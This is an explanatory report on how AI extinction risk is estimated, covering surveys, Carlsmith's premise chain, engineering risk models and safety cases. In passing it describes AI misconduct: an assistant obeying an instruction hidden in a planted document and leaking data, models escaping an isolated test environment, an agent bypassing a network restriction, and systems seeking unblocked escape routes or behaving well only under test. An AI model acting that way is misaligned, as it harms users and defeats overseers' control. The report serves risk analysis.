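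Even full parity would apply only to ordinary questions. Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse when FRI tested them on "if this, then that" questions about a year earlier. He adds that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in mathematics that year, and it had solved one by November.

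Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found the groups in the same order as in the tournament. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

### What a short-range record can certify

A good score on short-range questions shows that a person can gather evidence, turn it into a probability and avoid some common mistakes. The outcomes of those questions can also expose a false premise behind a person's estimate of extinction risk. Someone whose low estimate depends on slow AI progress has reason to raise it after the Olympiad result. Someone who believed AI would soon be able to copy itself and evade shutdown should lower their estimate if it keeps failing tests of those abilities.

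The record is much less useful for judging a probability below 1%. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 0.38% to each of 1,000 events, about four should happen. Nobody has scored superforecasters on thousands of such forecasts about new technology, and good calibration at 10% or 60% doesn't guarantee it at 0.38%. It would also be hard to tell from outcomes which of the tournament's two medians, 0.38% or 3%, is more accurate. AI is only one threat, and the outcome is 74 years away. Even if humanity faced 112 separate threats, each as dangerous as AI, and survived them all until 2100, that would favour 0.38% over 3% by only about 20 to one.

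Forecasters with good short-range records also disagree with each other. According to Hadshar's comparison, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' median, though the definitions may differ slightly. Good short-range records are compatible with both figures, so we can't use such records to confirm either one. By the standard used in this report, the extinction forecasts are therefore not grounded, however good the forecasters are at other questions.

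Smaller disasters may offer a partial test. FRI's experts give a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and its superforecasters give 70%. Both groups see a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. AIRO also includes forecasts of smaller losses, and Harford suggests that we might learn something from these about larger ones.

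But small disasters could be a reason to think a large one is either more or less likely. A series of deadly accidents might show that AI is harder to control than people thought. It might also lead governments to impose safeguards that make a far larger disaster less likely, as some members of FRI's panel expect. Two forecasters who correctly predict the accidents could therefore still draw opposite conclusions about extinction.

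## AI researchers' estimates of extinction

Few people outside the field follow forecasting panels, and the estimates that reached the general public in September 2026 came from individual AI researchers. In a post on X that drew more than 110 million views, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly backed him, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under human control. According to Axios, many people saw his post as a communications blunder or fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

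Hubinger specified both an event and a deadline, whereas most of the figures called p(doom) lack one or the other.

### What p(doom) covers

P(doom) has no agreed definition. Some people use it to mean literal extinction, as Axios notes, while others also count the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The table lists some well-known estimates. Most come from Axios, and the others from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

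| Person | Event | Time limit | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | 10 years | None reported | Over 10% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction | None reported | None reported | About 50% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | None reported | None reported | At least 10% |
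| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction | None reported | None reported | 10% to 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | None reported | 25% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | "Doom", not defined further | None reported | None reported | 99.99% |

Time limits make a large difference. If the risk were the same every year, Williams's 70% over three years would be about 33% a year, compared with about 1% for Hubinger. Nanda may agree with Hubinger, or he may mean a much longer period and a much lower yearly risk.

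Williams's 70% figure applies only if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not agree to slow down. If he thought there was a 50% chance of both conditions holding, and put the risk at 10% otherwise, his overall estimate would be 40% (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%).

Some warnings concern loss of control rather than extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He gave no number. He also wrote that most people "could die" if humans lose control of superintelligence, so he treats loss of control and mass death as separate steps.

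Hinton himself calls such figures wild guesses, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on them. Estimates from famous people are also a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe, because journalists tend to quote people with striking views.

### The 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The group wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15% of them (2,778 people) took part.

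Nearly all the respondents answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For the first, they had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The median for the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%. The second question had three versions, and each respondent received one at random:

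| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Headlines reported the results as a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity, but the question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low.

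Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he criticised their "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and objected that some required respondents to assume that machines that outperform humans would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

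Grace replied that there should be at least one survey of whether AI researchers consider the risk real. She later added that half the respondents answered a question about everyday harms, such as misinformation, before seeing any mention of extinction, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The assumption that Dietterich disliked cannot explain the result either, because the three versions in the table all omitted it and their medians were at least as high.

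His other complaint, that he doubted most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, is harder to answer. Only about 10% of them said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Grace agrees that the answers are rough guesses, and values them mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

The result could also have been different if the 85% who did not reply had answered. On the first question, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least 5%. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have given it that much, the median for everyone AI Impacts contacted would be below 5%. Grace thinks a large bias is unlikely, because the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and many respondents were paid about $50. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given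 the subject little or no thought, and so had little reason to seek out the survey. Whatever the non-respondents believe, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 10%.

Other answers show how much the wording mattered. Respondents thought machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116, although the two are nearly the same. They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but AI solved one in 2026.

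The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in the previous year's survey, but the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Researchers may have held a stable opinion, since this question already assumed that such machines would exist. The results would also look the same if people wrote down 5% for any danger they considered serious but unlikely.

### Newer surveys

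In a larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers and found that they mostly worry about things other than extinction. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks than benefits. The team collected the responses in the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models came out.

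The UCL team also asked researchers what worried them most about AI. The answers told "a very different story" from the public talk of existential threats, according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This is consistent with the 2023 survey, because someone can worry most about misinformation and still put the probability of extinction at 5%. Misinformation was the most widespread concern in that survey too. Grace points out that only 4% of those invited to the UCL survey responded, though she has an interest in the comparison.

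AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of the 25 leading researchers interviewed ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

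That majority suggests serious concern, but we can't infer a probability of extinction from it. Even a 1% chance would be an enormous risk, so a researcher who gives that estimate might want a slowdown as much as one who says 30%. The 2023 survey is probably still the best source of probability estimates from a large sample of AI researchers, though its respondents had used much weaker systems than today's.

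### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Neither surveys nor public statements usually show how anyone arrived at a number. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out his reasoning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which later helped to fund the AI Impacts survey. He divided the route to a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

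| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands its strategic position and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Making such AI safe is much harder than making AI that seeks power in unintended ways but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
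| Some of the AI in use seeks power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities and rounded the result to 5%. The *Reactor Safety Study* calculated the probabilities of accident sequences in much the same way, but its analysts had records of power cuts and pump failures. Carlsmith had no comparable records and had to judge all six probabilities himself.

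Readers can see from the chain where they disagree with him. Someone who accepts every premise except the third, and puts that at 5% because safe AI looks easy to build, gets a total of 0.6%, while someone who puts it at 80% gets about 10%. In May 2022, about a year after his original estimate of 5%, Carlsmith reported that his own estimate had risen to more than 10%, so the original was not precise enough to distinguish 5% from 10%.

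### Do long chains make a disaster look unlikely?

Nate Soares, who now heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviewed Carlsmith's report and objected that splitting an event into many stages tends to lower the total probability, and can make almost any event look improbable, because people hesitate to give any stage a probability near 100%. If they give each stage 80%, the total is 26% with six stages and 11% with ten.

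People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier stages have already happened. Nate Silver made this mistake when he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, human defences would probably have proved weak, so the next stage should be more likely than it looks today. If small corrections of this kind raised Carlsmith's first five probabilities to 80%, 90%, 60%, 80% and 60%, the total would be 20%, almost four times his figure.

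Carlsmith's method is valid in principle, since he asked for each probability given the earlier premises. Soares questions whether people can do this well, but the bias he describes can also exaggerate the risk. If an analyst lists six things that must all go *right* for humanity to survive and gives each of them 80%, the chance of survival is 26% and the risk of catastrophe is 74%. Because people are reluctant to give probabilities near 100%, a chain of premises tends to understate the probability of its final outcome, whether that is catastrophe or survival.

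Detailed scenarios can have the opposite effect. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations. The combination cannot be more likely than the break alone, but it received higher estimates, probably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

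The AI Impacts survey shows a similar pattern. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind. Yet the researchers who estimated it gave a median of 10%, against 5% for the broader question, and their mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. Chance alone would produce a difference in means this large less than 1% of the time, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern. Naming a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine, or some respondents may have read the question as assuming that people had already lost control.

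Both effects could apply to Carlsmith's report, which describes a detailed scenario and breaks it into stages. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger in estimates of AI risk, so neither justifies raising or lowering his overall estimate.

### Uncertainty about the inputs

Alex Bates argued in a 2022 essay that estimates like Carlsmith's look too high because they use a single number for each premise. He kept Carlsmith's structure but gave each premise a range of probabilities, based on what different people believed. He then drew a value at random from each range, multiplied the values together and repeated this many times. Most of the results were low and a few were very high. His best estimate of the risk was about 1.6%.

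Suppose, in a simpler case, that a catastrophe requires two premises to be true, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with no way to tell which. The four equally likely combinations give total probabilities of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median is 9%, so the risk is probably fairly low. But the mean is 25%, which is also what an analyst would get by using 50% for each premise.

Someone who has to bet on the catastrophe should use 25%. Bates's figure is lower because it relies on a geometric average, which in this example is 9%. As with panels of experts, the choice of average can affect the result more than the evidence does. Uncertainty about independent inputs does not by itself reduce the overall probability of disaster. If the inputs tend to be high or low together, uncertainty increases that probability. In the example, if both premises always have the same probability, the average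 probability of catastrophe is 41%.

Bates's argument supports research into whether a few premises are much more likely than they seem. If most of the danger comes from that possibility, settling the question would change the estimate a great deal.

### Biases in each direction

Critics often attribute high estimates to the kind of people who make them. People who work on AI safety usually chose the field because they already thought the danger was serious, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament a far larger share of the experts than of the superforecasters had attended effective altruist meetings. Selection also lowers estimates among people who build AI, since those who expect it to end in disaster are less likely to make a career of building it.

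In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave somewhat higher estimates than the rest. This is some evidence of selection, meaning that worried people are more likely to study the subject, but studying it could also make people worried. Selection probably explains part of the gap between safety researchers and other AI researchers. It does not explain the survey's median estimate of 5%, because the median was also 5% among respondents who had hardly considered the subject.

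The evidence for commercial motives is weaker. People suspected Anthropic of fear marketing because a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. But Coxon had resigned, and telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future products is unlikely to help sell shares. Axios notes that influential figures had voiced similar estimates for years. AI companies also have reasons to play down the risk, because high estimates invite regulation. At NASA, pressure to keep flying coincided with estimates that were far too low. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers in industry and in universities both had medians of at least 5%, so the figure does not depend on the answers of company staff.

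Researchers might also hide high estimates for fear of sounding alarmist, or exaggerate their estimates to fit in with worried colleagues. AI Impacts published its survey data without respondents' names, so they had little reason to fear ridicule, yet their median was lower than most of the figures that well-known researchers give in public. This does not suggest widespread hidden alarm, but the comparison is crude because the two groups consist of different people. A better test would ask the same researchers in public and in private.

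The tournament researchers' format experiment points to another possible upward bias, which is that people who write 5% may mean a far smaller number. Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy way of writing a tiny number. Her reply is persuasive for the high answers but less so for the median, because someone with no settled estimate has nothing to round and may choose a percentage that sounds small.

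The best-supported problem with these estimates is the lack of feedback. Unlike Chicago's rain forecasters, people who estimate the risk of extinction never see how their forecasts turn out. This is a good reason to distrust the precision of every figure, including the very low ones, but not a reason to think the figures are too high or too low.

### Before and after a talk

An experiment at Harvard University in March 2026 gives some idea of how easily such estimates change. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human survival. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

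The question was almost the same as the first version in the AI Impacts survey, but participants had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 29 moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range.

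| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The effect was largest among people who had heard little about the subject, and their confidence in their answers also rose the most. Changing one's mind after hearing a new argument can be reasonable, so the rise does not show that the audience was gullible. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

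The ranges make individual changes hard to measure. A change from 59% to 61% counts as 20 points, while a change from 41% to 59% counts as none. Some participants may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, Soares, who was one of the two researchers, although the poll was anonymous. The study had no comparison group.

Before Soares spoke, the audience's average estimate was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023. This gap of 34 percentage points was much larger than the rise of about six points after an hour of argument. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the question was slightly different, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. Together these differences produced the gap, but their separate effects cannot be determined from the study. Kestin and Soares did not survey the audience again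 weeks later, so the rise may not have lasted. A similar audience that heard a sceptic instead might have moved just as far in the other direction.

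## Attempts to calculate AI risk as engineers do

Analysts could check the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure for how often reactors lose outside power against records of power cuts, so an hour of argument would not have changed it. They have no such records for checking estimates of AI risk. To replace a judged figure with a calculated one, they would need a list of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, data on how often each step in them happens, and a system that stays the same long enough for the data to apply. They would also need to agree on how an AI system's abilities lead to harm.

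Since 2025, several research groups have tried to calculate AI risk as engineers do. They have produced methods, a spreadsheet and first estimates for cyberattacks, but no tested probability of a catastrophe.

### Adapting the reactor method

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt. Reactor analysts start from the known failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. Nobody can work out a modern AI system's behaviour this way, because it comes from training. Developers also keep retraining the system, and it may fail in ways they never thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

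Assessors therefore start with the system's characteristics instead of its components. They go through its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could damage. For each item, they imagine the highest level the system could plausibly reach, keep everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They can then look at combinations. For example, planning skill, knowledge of computer security and privileged network access may each be fairly harmless alone but together allow a sophisticated attack.

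The assessors also have to consider harm from both an AI system's successes and its failures. The system might invent an effective new scam, or it might misunderstand cause and effect while helping to run a power plant. Wisakanto and colleagues expect success at harmful tasks to cause the larger disasters. They concede that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, so the method samples the possibilities.

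Next, the assessors trace a path from each characteristic to a harm. In one example, an attacker plants a document in the collection that an AI assistant consults. The assistant retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows an instruction hidden in it, and sends confidential data to an outsider. Assessors can work forwards from the assistant's ability to take in documents, as in an event tree, or backwards from the leak, as in a fault tree. Paths to larger disasters have more steps and pass through institutions such as banks or hospitals, where small harms can accumulate or spread.

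The assessors then give each outcome one of six severity levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with rough equivalents for other kinds of damage. They choose a likelihood from a scale on which most levels span one order of magnitude. To find it, they multiply the probabilities of the steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, given the ability) × P(harm, given misuse)

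Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system has a dangerous ability, a 10% chance that someone misuses it within the year, and a 1% chance that the misuse kills thousands of people. Multiplying these gives 9 in 10,000, which falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Tests of the system could support the 90%, but the other two numbers would probably be judgements. If both were three times too low, the true figure would be 81 in 10,000, one band higher.

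The evidence for each part of such an estimate varies a great deal:

| Part of the estimate | Typical evidence | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| What the system can do | Benchmarks and attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour | Measured, but only as a minimum |
| How many people use it | Usage records | Measured |
| Whether someone misuses it, or it acts harmfully by itself | Tests, incident reports, expert opinion | Mostly judged |
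| How the harm spreads through society | Comparable past events, simulations, expert opinion | Mostly judged |
| How severe the harm is | Past disasters, economic and epidemic models | Partly measured for familiar harms, judged for new ones |

Capability tests give only a minimum because a system that fails a test may succeed with better instructions or tools.

Bands avoid false precision, but they do not make the judgements more accurate. The framework gives everyday examples to help assessors choose a band, but some of the examples are in the wrong one. Rolling a double six three times in a row has a probability of about 1 in 47,000, but the framework uses it to illustrate the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. An assessor who relied on this example would overestimate a risk by a factor of at least 46. The tournament researchers' survey showed that the choice of examples may strongly affect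 people's estimates of small risks.

The rules for combining estimates can also raise or lower the result. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team uses the highest estimate, which tends to overstate the risk of each scenario. But the final report card shows only the highest risk level among the scenarios, not their total. Fifty independent scenarios with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each would give about a 5% chance of at least one happening, yet the report card would look the same as if there were only one. A separate table shows how many scenarios fall into each band.

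Wisakanto and colleagues describe their spreadsheet as an early version in initial user testing. Experts who reviewed the framework recommended calibration exercises for assessors, similar to the seed questions in Cooke's method. Without such scoring, a completed assessment documents the assessors' judgements well but leaves their accuracy untested.

### From a test score to a sum of money

Researchers have gone further with cyberattacks, where they have past incidents to work from. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray et al., 2025) sets out a general method for estimating how much AI adds to an existing risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyber risk. It divides each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and estimates how AI changes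 the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage.

The measured input is an AI model's score on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. Experts have to translate this score into a probability, because the tests don't measure the probability of harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet et al., 2025) describes how an earlier study did this. Researchers showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult test problems that an AI model could solve, then asked them how likely attackers with access to such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack.

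An example with invented numbers shows what happens to the score. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year. An attack succeeds if the group breaks in (20%), spreads through the network (50%) and avoids detection (40%), so 4% of attempts succeed. If each success costs the victim $2 million, the yearly damage is

100 × 5 × 0.04 × $2 million = $40 million

Now a new AI model solves harder problems on the test. After looking at these problems, the experts raise their estimate of the chance of breaking in from 20% to 30%. The overall success rate rises to 6% and the yearly damage to $60 million, so the new model adds an estimated $20 million in damage a year. If AI also increased the number of groups to 120 and the attempts per group to six, the yearly damage would be about $86 million.

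The test score affects the result only through the experts' decision to change 20% to 30%. Experts who saw the same score but chose 22% would put the effect at $4 million, and those who chose 60% would put it at $80 million.

The real models use ranges instead of single values. Murray and colleagues fit a probability curve to the experts' estimates for each step, then draw random values from these curves many times to produce a range for the yearly damage. This range reflects the uncertainty the experts stated. But if the experts' ranges are too narrow, as they usually are, the final range will probably be too narrow as well.

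Most current models also treat the uncertainties about different steps as independent. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so errors in estimating the two steps are likely to go in the same direction. As with the premises in Carlsmith's chain, treating linked steps as independent underestimates the average chance that all of them succeed. Modelling these links is laborious, because five inputs have ten possible pairs and ten inputs have 45.

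Barrett and colleagues found that AI increased the success, speed and reach of attacks, though for different reasons in different models. They acknowledge significant uncertainty and argue that detailed numbers help experts find exactly where they disagree. This reasonable claim resembles the case for Carlsmith's chain of premises. The cyber models are better grounded than his chain because researchers can draw on past attacks for the damage expected without AI, but their estimates of what AI adds still depend on judgement.

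Some of that judgement came from AI models playing the part of experts. This is cheap, and a few studies have found that the models' answers correlate well with those of human experts. But the two groups could agree and both be wrong. The method also risks circularity, because the models supplying the estimates are the same kind of system as those being assessed.

### What the workshop found missing

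*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop at which 22 experts discussed these methods. Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote the report, so its criticisms come partly from people who build the risk models. The choice of method matters in practice because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, and there is no agreement on what that is.

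The report's most serious criticism is that the calculations may leave out part of the danger. Reactor analysts can set limits on what a plant can do, whereas a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that nobody has listed. Analysts have to pick a few scenarios, so the workshop concluded that many current methods may give a lower bound on the risk. This holds only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high. An analyst who covers a tenth of the danger but overestimates that part twentyfold will get a total that is twice the true risk.

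Data on failures are also poor. Incident databases often record that something went wrong but not which AI system was involved or what it contributed. Companies have little reason to publicise their failures, and different sources give very different figures for the same damage. As criminals make AI part of their normal work, researchers are also losing the baseline of attacks without AI that they need to calculate how much it adds. They may have to recruit volunteers instead and compare the volunteers' performance with and without AI.

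Even good data go out of date quickly. Most models describe one attack against one fixed set of defences, but defenders install new protections and attackers change their methods, sometimes within a single attack. Developers also release more capable AI systems. Analysts could add these changes to a model, but each addition requires estimating more inputs.

Researchers also disagree on how to represent the way an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. Besides chains of steps, some use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects that give the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. Analysts can revise these probabilities as evidence arrives, and the diagram can include defences as well as attacks. But the number of probabilities grows quickly as causes are added, and an event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs 1,024. Standard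 networks also cannot represent loops, such as an attack that leads to a better defence, which leads to a different attack. Researchers share a catalogue of steps for cyberattacks, but nothing equivalent exists for biological weapons or loss of control.

Finally, analysts have no outcomes to check estimates of catastrophe against. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial substitutes, such as testing individual parts of a model and checking whether its conclusions survive small changes in the inputs. They also recommend comparing several models built on different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage but the same answer about which of three safeguards would reduce it most. Such agreement can help people choose a safeguard, as the ranking of weaknesses did for reactors, but it cannot show that either estimate is right.

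### Safety cases

AI companies have begun to borrow another tool from engineering, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. A safety case can include a calculated probability but doesn't need one. A company might instead argue that a system lacks a dangerous ability, or that several safeguards would stop it from doing harm.

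In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for what safety cases should cover when the company trains its most advanced models. The topics include technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigations. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

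OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises it. A model moves through three stages (research, use by staff and public release) and must pass a safety review before each move. OpenAI uses four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. During research it depends mainly on restrictions and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm.

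The news report gives several measured times in describing these layers, but no probability that they will fail. OpenAI therefore does not appear to have offered a calculated risk of catastrophe.

Calculating a probability of catastrophe for AI would be difficult because the layers of protection may not fail independently. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment during a security test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models used one internal service both to pass messages between agents that should have been separate and to reach the internet. One weakness defeated two barriers, as in a common-cause failure at a reactor.

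AI incidents also provide data. On 20 September an AI agent in training bypassed a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI says it can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure is measurable and useful, but it excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide to give the order.

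Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a developer may define a system's use so narrowly that the safety case leaves out the worst dangers, and that one false claim can invalidate the whole case. Jackson and colleagues see safety cases and risk models as complementary, because a model can supply probabilities as evidence and the safety case explains why that evidence justifies going ahead.

### Which AI risks can be calculated?

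Some AI risks are already close to ordinary engineering problems. Suppose a coding agent wrongly deletes a customer's files once in 100,000 tasks. If customers give it a million tasks a day, the developer will see about 100 deletions in ten days. That is enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% and to check whether a repair worked. Cyberattacks are harder to count because victims may hide them and attackers adapt, but they happen often enough for analysts to correct their models.

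Loss of control to a system more capable than its operators differs from a mechanical failure because a capable AI system with harmful goals might look for the branch that an analyst left out of the fault tree. Suppose there are 1,000 possible routes out of a secure environment and the designers have blocked all but one. A fault that leads to one route at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the open one. A system that can try every route, or work out which one is open, will almost always get out, so the share of blocked routes is a poor measure of the risk.

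Testing has a similar problem. By the rule of three described earlier, 3,000 trials without a failure suggest a failure rate below about one in 1,000, but only if the trials resemble real use. A system may behave well because it recognises the test, so even a million trials without a failure might not put an upper limit on how often it misbehaves elsewhere. A new and more capable model may also differ from the one that passed.

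Reactor safety offers the best historical reason to expect these methods to improve. Rasmussen's team also had to fill gaps in its data with judgement, yet its central estimate was within a factor of about five of the later record. AI researchers are collecting incidents and building more realistic tests, and escapes from isolation could be counted as near misses. Some dangers may not need a probability, and Touzet and colleagues favour firm guarantees against outcomes that society considers unacceptable, with calculated probabilities for other risks.

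But Rasmussen's team knew the physics of an overheated core, and the pumps in its records did not become more capable every few months, as AI systems do. Jackson and colleagues note that loss of control has no historical cases to work from. Records of how often today's systems evade a monitor may be a poor guide to a system that understands the monitor better than its designers do, and more data of the same kind would not solve this problem.

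Better methods will probably improve estimates of some parts of the risk of losing control of AI more than others. Researchers can measure how often current models break rules, how quickly monitors catch them and whether safeguards fail together. They cannot yet measure whether a much more capable system would try to take control, or whether it would succeed. Suppose a calculation multiplies four probabilities, three of them measured to within 10% and the fourth a judgement that could lie anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The answer will be uncertain by a factor of at least 100.

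## Choosing AI policy without a grounded probability

Governments and AI companies have to make decisions about advanced AI now, although nobody has a grounded estimate of the danger. Some people who accept this argue that costly policies should not be based on guesses, while others argue that nobody should build such systems without first showing that they are safe. A third group would use judged probabilities with care, and a recent proposal would use two other numbers alongside the single probability.

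### Keeping guesses out of costly policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using these numbers. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a good track record, and that none of these is available for extinction from AI.

Car insurers have records of similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which records they use. For AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these indicates whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* adds that the starting probability depends on how the event is described. "A new technology going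 wrong" suggests one figure and "a catastrophe for a whole species" another, and there is no principled way to choose between them.

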